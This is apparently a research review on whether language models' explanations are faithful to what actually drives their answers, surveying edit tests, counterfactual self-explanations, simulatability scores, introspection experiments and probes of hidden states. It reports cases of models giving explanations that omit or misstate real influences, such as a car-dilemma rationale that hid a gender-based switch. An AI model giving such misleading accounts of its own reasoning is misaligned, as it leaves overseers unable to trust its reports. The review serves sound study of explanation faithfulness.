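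When a model simulates people's attitudes, caution that it doesn't mention could easily affect its answers. It might rate a divorce 5 because the story mentions Islam and its training discourages strong claims about religious groups, then explain that every marriage is different. If the ratings spread out after the religion is removed from the story, that would reveal the caution. A warning in the prompt may not help, since when Matton and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes, the faithfulness of their explanations didn't improve and in some cases fell.

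The scores were lower on 30 questions from medical licensing exams, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question was about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and denied being underweight. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. The question didn't involve a social stereotype, so developers' desire to avoid offensive answers can't explain every mismatch.

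The bias questions are closer to opinion questions than most questions used to test faithfulness, since they ask for social judgements without a correct answer. But the models answered in their own voice, and developers have since released much stronger models. The models also wrote each explanation before the answer, so the explanation may have carried an influence that it didn't mention, as in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments.

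### Supplying what the model said was missing

A model can also explain a choice by saying what the alternatives lacked. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models answer factual questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. The models then named a candidate they had ruled out and said what its profile lacked. Rastogi tested these reasons by supplying the missing fact.

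In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's stated reason for rejecting the film *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added the claim that the director had died in 2010 and asked again in a new conversation. This time the model chose that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original choice. The claim about the director didn't have to be true, because the stated reason was only that the profile lacked this information.

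Rastogi also added each sentence to a candidate the model had never mentioned. This produced four comparisons. Rastogi ran them on three models with four candidates, on three other models with four candidates, and on the first three models with six candidates. In the table, "25 to 7" means that the answer moved to the edited candidate only under the first condition on 25 questions, and only under the second on seven. The p-values include a correction for running 12 tests.

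| Comparison | First three models, four candidates | Other three models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both added to the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.00) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both added to the unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
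| Missing fact added to the rejected candidate against the unmentioned one | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 to 18 (p = 1.00) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the rejected candidate against the unmentioned one | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.00) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The first result is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26. The effect is small in absolute terms, a net gain of 18 switches in about 380 questions. It did not clearly replicate in the other three models or with six candidates, though the differences were in the same direction.

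If a model really rejects candidates for lacking a date of death, adding the date should help both the rejected candidate and an unmentioned one that also lacks it. No run showed a reliable effect on both. The strongest result was unrelated to the content of the reason. An irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate was probably the model's second choice. With six candidates, its average probability before any edit was more than twice that of the unmentioned one, so even a small change to the text might have been enough to make the model choose it. Rastogi tried to test this explanation, but too few questions were suitable.

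The two kinds of sentence also differed in how naturally they read. Among the third of questions where they differed least, the main odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The study also has a single author and tested openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from only about three independent families. I think the design is good and the first result is suggestive.

Some of the models' stated reasons can be shown to be false without an experiment. When the models specifically complained that a fact was missing from the profile, the profile contained that fact about 32% of the time.

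The design would suit opinions well, because people often justify a rating by what is absent. Suppose a model rates the couple's divorce 4 and writes that nothing suggests the husband is violent. The researcher could add to one copy that he has hit his wife, and to another that he has changed jobs. The job change is a control, because a model whose rating varies between 4 and 5 may change it after almost any edit.

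### Asking the model for the edit

A researcher can also let the model choose the edit by asking what change would have led it to answer differently. It might reply, "I would have rated the divorce 8 if the husband had been violent." This is a self-generated counterfactual explanation. To check it, the researcher makes the change and asks the question again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer.

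An explanation of this kind is valid if the edit changes the answer as predicted, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains why both properties matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model approves of a divorce once a couple have lived apart for at least four years, and that this couple have lived apart for one. An explanation that the model would have approved after 15 years is valid but reveals little about where the threshold is, while one that gives three years is invalid because the model would still not have approved.

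Minimality is normally hard to check, because nobody can try every possible rewording of a story. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with two to four simple features. In one task, a model predicted from age and education whether an American earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. The other two tasks were about house prices and heart disease.

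To measure the size of an edit, they used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range and averages the shares. They then calculated:

excess distance = distance from the original to the model's edit − distance from the original to the nearest case with the other answer

In the invented example, if separations range from 0 to 20 years and nothing else varies, the model's edit of 15 years has an excess distance of 14/20 − 3/20, or 0.55.

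When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave a valid one, but the edits were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but its edits overshot by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked what would have made it predict a price above $1.5 million, it described the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest that would work.

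When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The share of exactly minimal edits rose to 14.9% across the three tasks, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

This trade-off is evidence about self-knowledge. Anyone who knows that big houses cost more can say that a model would price a mansion above $1.5 million, without knowing anything about that model. Only the smaller edits require knowing where the model's own answers change, and the models got those wrong. An accurate explanation from a model, like one from Nisbett and Wilson's participants, may draw only on what an outside observer could have guessed.

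Mayne and colleagues partly ruled out two simpler causes of the failures, unstable answers and poor arithmetic. In Llama 3.3 70B, the model they checked for stability, 91.4% of invalid edits on the income task stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could nearly always tell which of four cases was closest to the original, so arithmetic was not their problem. The researchers then read 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1. These compared the sizes of possible edits correctly but never addressed how the model itself would respond to them, and they often read as if some other system were making the predictions. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

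*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten Llama and Qwen models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models did better, with the share of a model's edits that changed its answer rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. They also more often edited the words that people had marked as evidence.

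Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible. All of Mayne's models were fairly large, so the gains from 1 billion parameters upwards may already have happened. The tasks also differ, since changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review will reverse most classifiers' verdicts, and a larger model may simply be better at finding such words. The film-review study measured how close each edit was to the original text but could not identify the smallest edit that would have worked.

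In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, some of them subjective, and also found that the models' counterfactuals often failed to change the answer. They propose having the model generate many varied counterfactuals and keeping one that changes the answer when tested. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction.

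For attitudes, this fits Wang's view of rationales as a source of hypotheses. A model asked what would have raised its rating of 4 might suggest violence, grown-up children or the consent of both families, and a researcher can test all three in an afternoon.

### What edits can't separate

All these experiments assume that a researcher can change one consideration without changing the others. Even a simple edit may fail to do this. In the question about drugs, Matton and colleagues' editing model changed the people's gender as well as their race, so the researchers had to relabel the consideration as "social identities". Changing only one consideration is even harder in a story about divorce. If the husband becomes violent, readers will also think differently about the children's safety and about who is to blame, and the rating may change for any of these reasons.

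Considerations can also interact. Suppose a model disapproves of divorce whenever a couple are devout or have young children. If a couple are devout and have young children, removing either consideration alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Each consideration gets an effect of zero, so an explanation that accurately cites both looks unfaithful. Removing both at once would reveal their effect, and Matton and colleagues suggest edits of this kind for future work. However, the number of versions to test grows quickly. Four considerations that can each be present or absent make 16 versions of the story, and ten make 1,024. Researchers can instead vary all the considerations at once across many stories and fit a weight to each, though simple weights miss interactions too.

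The country is especially hard to edit. If the couple are called Siti and Budi and have applied to a religious court, a model can infer that they probably live in Indonesia even after the researcher deletes the word. The edit will then seem to have little effect even if the country strongly affects the rating. Replacing "Indonesia" with "Sweden" but leaving the names and the court creates an odd story, and the rating might change because of the oddness. Changing all the details together avoids both problems but measures their combined effect, not the effect of the country alone.

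The country may also affect the rating through the reason the model states. Suppose the word "Indonesia" lowers the rating by leading the model to assume that divorce would shame both families. A rationale that cites shame and not the country would then be quite accurate. Matton and colleagues' method would still count the country as an influence the model failed to mention, and it would not score shame, because the story never mentions it. Adding the families' reactions to the story would measure only how the model responds to shame when the story states it, and the model may not have assumed any shame when it gave the original 4.

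## Whether stated reasons predict a model's other choices

An edit test can't score a reason that the question never mentions, such as family shame in a story that leaves out the families. But such a reason still has implications for other questions, so researchers can test whether reading it improves simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's other answers.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

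An observer can often predict a model's answers without reading its reasons. Anyone who has seen the model answer 4 for one Indonesian divorce will guess something near 4 for the next. A fair test therefore has to measure how much the explanation improves such guesses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind with four steps.

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
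2. A predictor, which is another model, sees the question, the answer and a related question. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
4. The model under test answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them) ÷ (1 − accuracy without them)

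The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without explanations, so NSG is the share of the possible improvement that came from adding explanations. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

The result depends heavily on which related questions the researchers choose. Questions that change only one fact reveal little about how the model combines considerations, but if too much changes, an observer needs information that no explanation would contain. For example, suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer must know what weight the model would give for a dollar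 bill.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, rather than invented cases. Six of their seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs and bank marketing. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, and every question had two possible answers.

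The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models did better, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

Average NSG was 42.8% for the diabetes dataset but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. The dilemmas are the closest of the seven datasets to moral opinions, so the overall scores probably overstate how much a model's stated reasons would reveal about its attitude to divorce.

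Some explanations were misleading. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

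In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age changed. So hidden social bias was not the usual cause of such failures. The models may just be bad at describing how they use information about education and occupation.

Some of the errors also arise because a model may give different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can make its answer fully predictable in those cases. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score has another cause.

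These gains come from a mix of two kinds of explanation, because the researchers randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested the two separately. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Post-hoc explanations, which come after the answer, raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while chains of thought, which come before it, raised the share by 18.4 to 24.0 points.

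Much of that larger gain was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The chain of thought mostly gave the predictor information about the passage. A rationale about divorce in Indonesia could likewise help an observer predict almost any model's answers by reminding the observer what people say about Indonesia.

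### Comparing the named reason with the pattern of choices

Researchers can also infer which considerations best explain a model's choices across many decisions, then compare these with the reasons the model gives. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) uses this method on choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, each rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on every attribute. The model chose one option and then said which attribute had mattered most.

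For each model and subject, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems. Each problem appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and which option came first, and the model answered each version three times. In the formulas, y_t is the number of times out of three that the model chose option A in version t, and p_t is the probability of choosing A:

y_t ~ Binomial(3, p_t)

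ln(p_t ÷ (1 − p_t)) = β₀ + the sum of β_f × d_tf over the four attributes f

Here d_tf is A's level on attribute f minus B's, and ranges from −2 to 2. The weight β_f measures how strongly that attribute affects the model's choices, and β₀ captures any general preference for the option labelled A. The attribute's contribution is β_f × d_tf, which favours A when positive and B when negative. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the option the formula predicts.

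Suppose a model answering as an Indonesian respondent has to choose the more justifiable of two divorces. The numbers below are invented, and β₀ is 0.

| Attribute | Weight (β) | Level in A minus level in B (d) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.0 | +1 | +1.0 |
| Families' approval | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Conflict | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Time apart | 0.2 | +2 | +0.4 |

The contributions add up to −0.2, so the probability of choosing A is about 45%. The formula therefore predicts B, and the families' approval is the factor inferred to drive the choice.

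On 100 new problems per subject, the formula matched 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight was 11% less accurate, so the models did weight some attributes more than others. But the attribute a model named matched the one the formula identified as driving its choice only 61.0% of the time. Agreement was 61.3% when Freedman and Toni instead asked the model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was. Some agreement would occur by chance, since usually only a few of the four attributes favour the chosen option.

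The inferred driver is an estimate, so the 61% figure probably makes the models' reports look worse than they are. In the example, the model has a 45% chance of choosing A. If it does, it will probably cite violence, but the formula will still identify the families' approval as the driver, even though approval counts against A. The formula predicts the wrong option in about a fifth of cases, and in those the stated reason will almost never match the inferred driver. If models always name an attribute that favours their choice, agreement in the remaining cases is 61.0 ÷ 80.4, or about 76%.

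Many of the other mismatches occur when two attributes contributed similar amounts to the choice. In a further analysis, Freedman and Toni chose the driver based on the option the model had actually picked. The model named an attribute other than the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% where they were furthest apart.

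The models' stated reasons still sometimes disagreed with the formula, which tended to be right when they did. The researchers took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the driver the formula inferred, then removed each from the question in turn. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The stated reasons were therefore often real influences, but not always the strongest ones. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute. They cited the thickness of the border on a drug's label in about 0.2% of the cases where the description included it.

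### Reporting preferences that researchers instilled

Inferred weights would be less of a problem if researchers knew a model's preferences in advance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences by fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples). They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character's preferences were random weights between −100 and +100 on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data contained 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

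The researchers then had the models make new choices as these characters and estimated how much weight they gave each attribute. The estimated weights correlated strongly with the intended ones (r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the fine-tuning had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from those choices.

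| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models guessing the instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights for new characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights for new characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

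Common sense can't explain the models' reports of the instilled weights, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without the fine-tuning, the original models could hardly guess these weights at all. The correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since it means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights behind the choices.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose for those characters and also for 100 new ones whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, such as Jean Valjean, who was choosing a cereal. The highest correlation the researchers know of in a similar test of people is about 0.80.

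This experiment is unusually close to the study of simulated attitudes because the models chose on someone else's behalf. However, the results for new characters could have an explanation that the random weights ruled out, which is that a model used the same general knowledge to choose Valjean's cereal and to describe his tastes. Training in reporting may also have taught the model to use the scale better.

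Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspected. Fine-tuning on choices might also have disposed the models to report the matching weights. Or the models may have learned facts about Macbeth and repeated them when asked. In that case, a different model fine-tuned on the same choices could presumably report the weights just as well. The same could be true of a model's account of its answers as an Indonesian.

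### Whether models have special access to themselves

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can introspect. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no extra information about how that process works. They add that a model may tell users what they want to hear.

They also argue that existing tests are poorly suited to language models. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, they say that edit tests rely on the assumption that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. This is doubtful when a model's answers can change between runs or with the punctuation. The tests also require each part of the input to contribute independently. But a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, so removing the relevant words may change nothing.

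Unstable answers matter less when a study compares averages over thousands of predictions made with and without explanations, because random variation affects both conditions. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in their paper because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

Their argument about access is less convincing, because a single process could still draw on the same stored information for both tasks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to find out experimentally whether it does. They count a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not.

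In one set of experiments, models had to predict features of answers they had not yet given, without using a chain of thought. For example, they predicted whether a number would be even or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

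The most important test compared how well Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour. The researchers trained both on the same number of examples of that behaviour, and Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model again to change its behaviour, and its predictions changed to match, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had memorised about how it used to behave. But the models failed to predict longer outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't improve their performance on other tests of self-awareness.

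Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its own output by self-simulation, which means computing its answer internally and then reporting a feature of it. A model could then predict that it would rate a divorce 4 without being able to report what caused that rating. Plunkett and colleagues point out that predicting an output is a very limited kind of introspection.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and measured NSG again.

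| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predict its choices more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. The Gemma models don't produce a separate reasoning trace, so access to one can't explain why their own explanations helped more. But the differences were small, since the other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% as much gain as the model's own. If a predictor is wrong 30% of the time without explanations, a three-point difference in NSG amounts to about one extra correct prediction in every hundred.

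Even this small advantage might come from ordinary differences between models rather than from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this objection to comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. Models with different training may weigh the same factors differently, which could make the other model's predictions less accurate.

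Suppose Claude generally gives more weight to chest pain when assessing heart disease, while Gemini gives more weight to age. If both explain the same diagnosis, each will probably cite the factor it generally weighs more. Claude's explanation will then predict Claude's other diagnoses better than Gemini's explanation would, even though it only describes Claude's general approach to heart disease and doesn't draw on any record of how Claude reached this diagnosis. In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues accept that models may simply have learned about themselves during training.

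A stricter test would use explanations from a model that behaves almost identically, such as a slightly different version of the same model. If those explanations worked equally well, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage. The study excluded models from the same family, so we can't tell from its results. The comparison would also be fairer if the outside model saw a thousand of the first model's answers instead of one. Binder and colleagues did give the outside model many examples, so unfamiliarity with the other model's habits is a less likely explanation for their result. Llama still had the advantage that it could run its own computation.

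Models may also have an ability they don't use when they explain themselves. In Mayne and colleagues' study of decision boundaries, even telling models to predict their own answers barely helped, and Binder's models needed thousands of training examples to do this well. The evidence so far shows that explanations contain a little information specific to the model that wrote them, but not that the model got it through introspection. For simulated attitudes, the advantage may be even smaller, because different models have learned much the same things about Indonesia.

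### Whether a reason is enough to account for the answer

A stated reason can improve predictions of a model's answer without determining it. "Marriage is a sacred bond" makes a low rating more likely, but it fits a 2 as well as a 4. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to explain how the model arrived at its output. They prove that sufficiency can depend on which inputs a researcher considers. For example, the sacredness of marriage might be enough to account for low ratings if every story is about a devout Indonesian couple, but not if some are about Swedish atheists.

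One method gives a model only its explanation and has it generate other inputs that could have led to that explanation, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which bias or shortcut to look for. The method's score, SCSuff, measures whether the explanation is sufficient across those inputs. Explanations were generally insufficient by this measure, and their sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size and accuracy.

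This approach could miss the influence of a cultural frame. If a model that reads about shame and sacred bonds imagines only couples from countries like Indonesia, it may give them all low ratings, and the explanation will look sufficient even if the ratings depend mostly on the country. A researcher would have to add couples from other countries to find out.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) scores each feature that a model cites on whether it is necessary, meaning that changing it changes the output, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that keeping it preserves the output. In a pilot with GPT-5.4, the features that the model ranked higher tended to score higher, so its ranking was partly right. But the scores depended on how drastically the researchers changed each feature, and the paper states that the scores don't recover the model's internal computations.

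### Training models to explain themselves better

Researchers can score a model's explanations and train the model to improve the scores. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded chains of thought that let another model predict the first model's answer to a related question. In one version, the related question was the original question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, removed. When a chain of thought led to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrote it to state that the cue had influenced the answer, and then trained on the new text.

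To score the cue version, they used the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers that the observer identifies × share of uninfluenced answers that the observer correctly clears)

An observer who correctly identifies 90% of influenced answers but only 40% of uninfluenced ones scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. A model therefore can't get a high score by claiming that every cue influenced it.

Training raised this score by 35 points. Prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general related questions, such as the same question about a different thing. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for it. A model that had learned to detect what influences its answers should have handled both kinds of cue. It seems more likely that much of the 35-point gain came from learning to mention one familiar kind of influence.

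*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewarded two small models for mentioning an added word or phrase if it had changed their answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. In one example, researchers ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If they add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model's answer changes to Jordan wanting to take credit, its explanation should mention "secretly".

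Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether an addition changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned the addition. For added words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3 8B. For added opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer, they report 0.66 and 0.61. The paper prints the same two figures for a different task with a different kind of training, so one pair may be a mistake.

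In that other task, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but they still often denied the word's effect when asked to explain their answers. Detecting an influence is evidently a separate skill from mentioning it, so a model that doesn't mention an influence may still have information about it.

The gains in mentioning influences carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to a different kind of addition. After Llama was trained only on added words, its correlation for added opinions was 0.18. Training it on added opinions didn't help with added words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

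Some of the improvement might come from changes in the model's decisions rather than in its explanations. Before training, the researchers labelled which additions were influential, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the trained model's decisions may have drifted towards those labels, which would also raise the score.

If training really improved a model's description of causes, the gains should appear in tests that the training didn't use. Sun found that improvement on one measure of faithfulness did not reliably carry over to others, which gives little reason to expect such gains. Plunkett and colleagues have the best evidence of wider improvement, but their new test still asked for attribute weights in the same format. Someone who wanted better explanations of simulated attitudes could train a model to report cues, then check whether it had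 also become more accurate about the considerations in a story about divorce. None of these studies tested a model on a task so different from its training.

### Predicting an answer without describing its cause

An explanation that predicts a model's behaviour well may still be wrong about what happens inside the model. Suppose a model answering as an Indonesian gives low ratings to divorce, cohabitation and single parenthood, and always cites family shame. An observer who reads about shame will correctly predict all three low ratings. The prediction will be correct if shame lowered the ratings, but also if the word "Indonesia" lowered them and the model cited shame only as an explanation afterwards.

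The two possibilities lead to different answers only on less typical questions, such as one about a divorce that both families welcome. Real records or survey items may include few of these, so a researcher may have to write them. Even then, some different mechanisms would give the same answers to every question anyone thought to ask. Similarly, a person who has watched a colleague make decisions for years can often predict the next one and give a sensible reason for it without knowing what the colleague was thinking.

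An accurate explanation can also score low. If the predictor already treats family shame as the reason Indonesians disapprove of divorce, a rationale that cites shame doesn't improve its predictions and has an NSG of zero, even if shame did lower the rating. This is a particular problem for stereotyped answers, which the predictor can guess from the country alone.

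## Comparing explanations with internal activity

An explanation can predict a model's answers and still be wrong about what produced them, so tests that use only prompts and answers can't determine which internal process the model used.

To test whether a stated reason reflects a model's internal activity, researchers can pick a concept the reason mentions, find it in the hidden states behind the answer, and weaken it or swap it for another. If this changes the answer, and similar changes to other concepts do not, the mentioned concept probably helped produce the answer.

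### Scoring a rationale concept by concept

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a three-step method for scoring post-hoc rationales. It tested three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Each model answered a question, then explained its answer.

1. Extract the concepts. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the rationale and picks out the concepts it presents as important.
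2. Test each concept inside the model that gave the answer.
3. Calculate the share of concepts that pass.

For a question x and a rationale e that names p concepts, the score is:

F(x, e) = number of named concepts that pass the test ÷ p

If a rationale for the 4 names religion, shame and violence, and only religion and shame pass, the score is 2/3. Omissions don't lower the score, so a rationale that names one minor influence and leaves out the main one can score 1. That omission would usually lower Matton and colleagues' correlation.

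The second step differs between the two kinds of task. For questions that link two facts, the researchers looked for the concept but didn't change it. One example is a question about the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model can answer by linking *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman, and Bergman to Sweden. The question doesn't mention Bergman, so he is a concept the model adds, like family shame in the question about divorce. If the rationale named him, the researchers checked whether he appeared in the hidden states for the film's title.

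They read those states with Patchscopes, a method that has the model put its own hidden states into words. They copied a state into a new prompt that asks "What is the following?" and let the model continue. They counted the test as passed if the output contained Bergman's name.

For the other task, sorting news articles and contract clauses into categories, they did change the hidden states. They represented each concept as a direction:

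c = average hidden state for texts with the concept − average hidden state for texts without it

They then subtracted more and more of that direction from the model's hidden state h, and fitted a line to the probability of the original answer:

h′ = h − λc, with λ between 0 and 1

probability of the original answer = β₀ + β₁ × λ

The slope β₁ estimates the effect of removing the concept, and Bhan and colleagues set it to zero if it was not statistically significant. If the probability of "business" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 as λ rises from 0 to 1, the slope is −0.30, so the concept supported the answer. But the published rule passes a concept only if its score is above zero, which would exclude this one. Bhan and colleagues presumably reverse the sign first, since otherwise the method would pass concepts whose removal makes the model more confident.

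The table gives average scores after correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Linked facts: correct / incorrect | News: correct / incorrect | Contracts: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% / 57.6% | 54.6% / 65.1% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% / 55.0% | 96.0% / 92.3% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% / 60.2% | 74.0% / 72.4% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% / 32.6% | 86.6% / 84.1% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

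Scores were higher after correct answers in nine of the 12 comparisons. Larger Gemma models did better on linked facts, but not consistently on the other tasks.

### Where NeuroFaith could be wrong

When Gemma 2 27B answered a linked-fact question correctly, its rationale named the right intermediate fact in 77.8% of cases, but the Patchscopes method detected that fact in the hidden states in only 64.9%. In at least 12.9% of cases, then, the model named the right fact although the method hadn't detected it. These averages don't support Bhan and colleagues' interpretation of the gap, which is that models sometimes identify the right fact internally but fail to express it.

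In some of those cases, the model may have associated *Persona* directly with Sweden and identified the director only when generating its explanation. The rationale would then be true about the film but unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In others, the model may have represented Bergman in hidden states where Patchscopes failed to detect him, or in states that the researchers didn't examine.

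Patchscopes can also produce false positives. The researchers inserted each hidden state into the third or fourth layer of the new run, so the model had many layers left in which to compute something further. If the state represented only "*Persona*", the model might describe it as a film by Ingmar Bergman, and Bergman would pass the test even though the model hadn't represented him while answering. The Gemma models also had 14 chances per question to produce the name, since states from seven layers were each inserted at two points. The extra chances probably don't explain most of the successes, because Bhan and colleagues report a gap of only about 10% between scores based on a single hidden state and on the full set.

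The news and contract tests are stronger because they change the hidden states, but they cover fewer concepts. The researchers started from a fixed list and kept only concepts that a probe could detect reasonably well. They checked each rationale only for concepts that the original text contained. This version would never test family shame in the short question about divorce.

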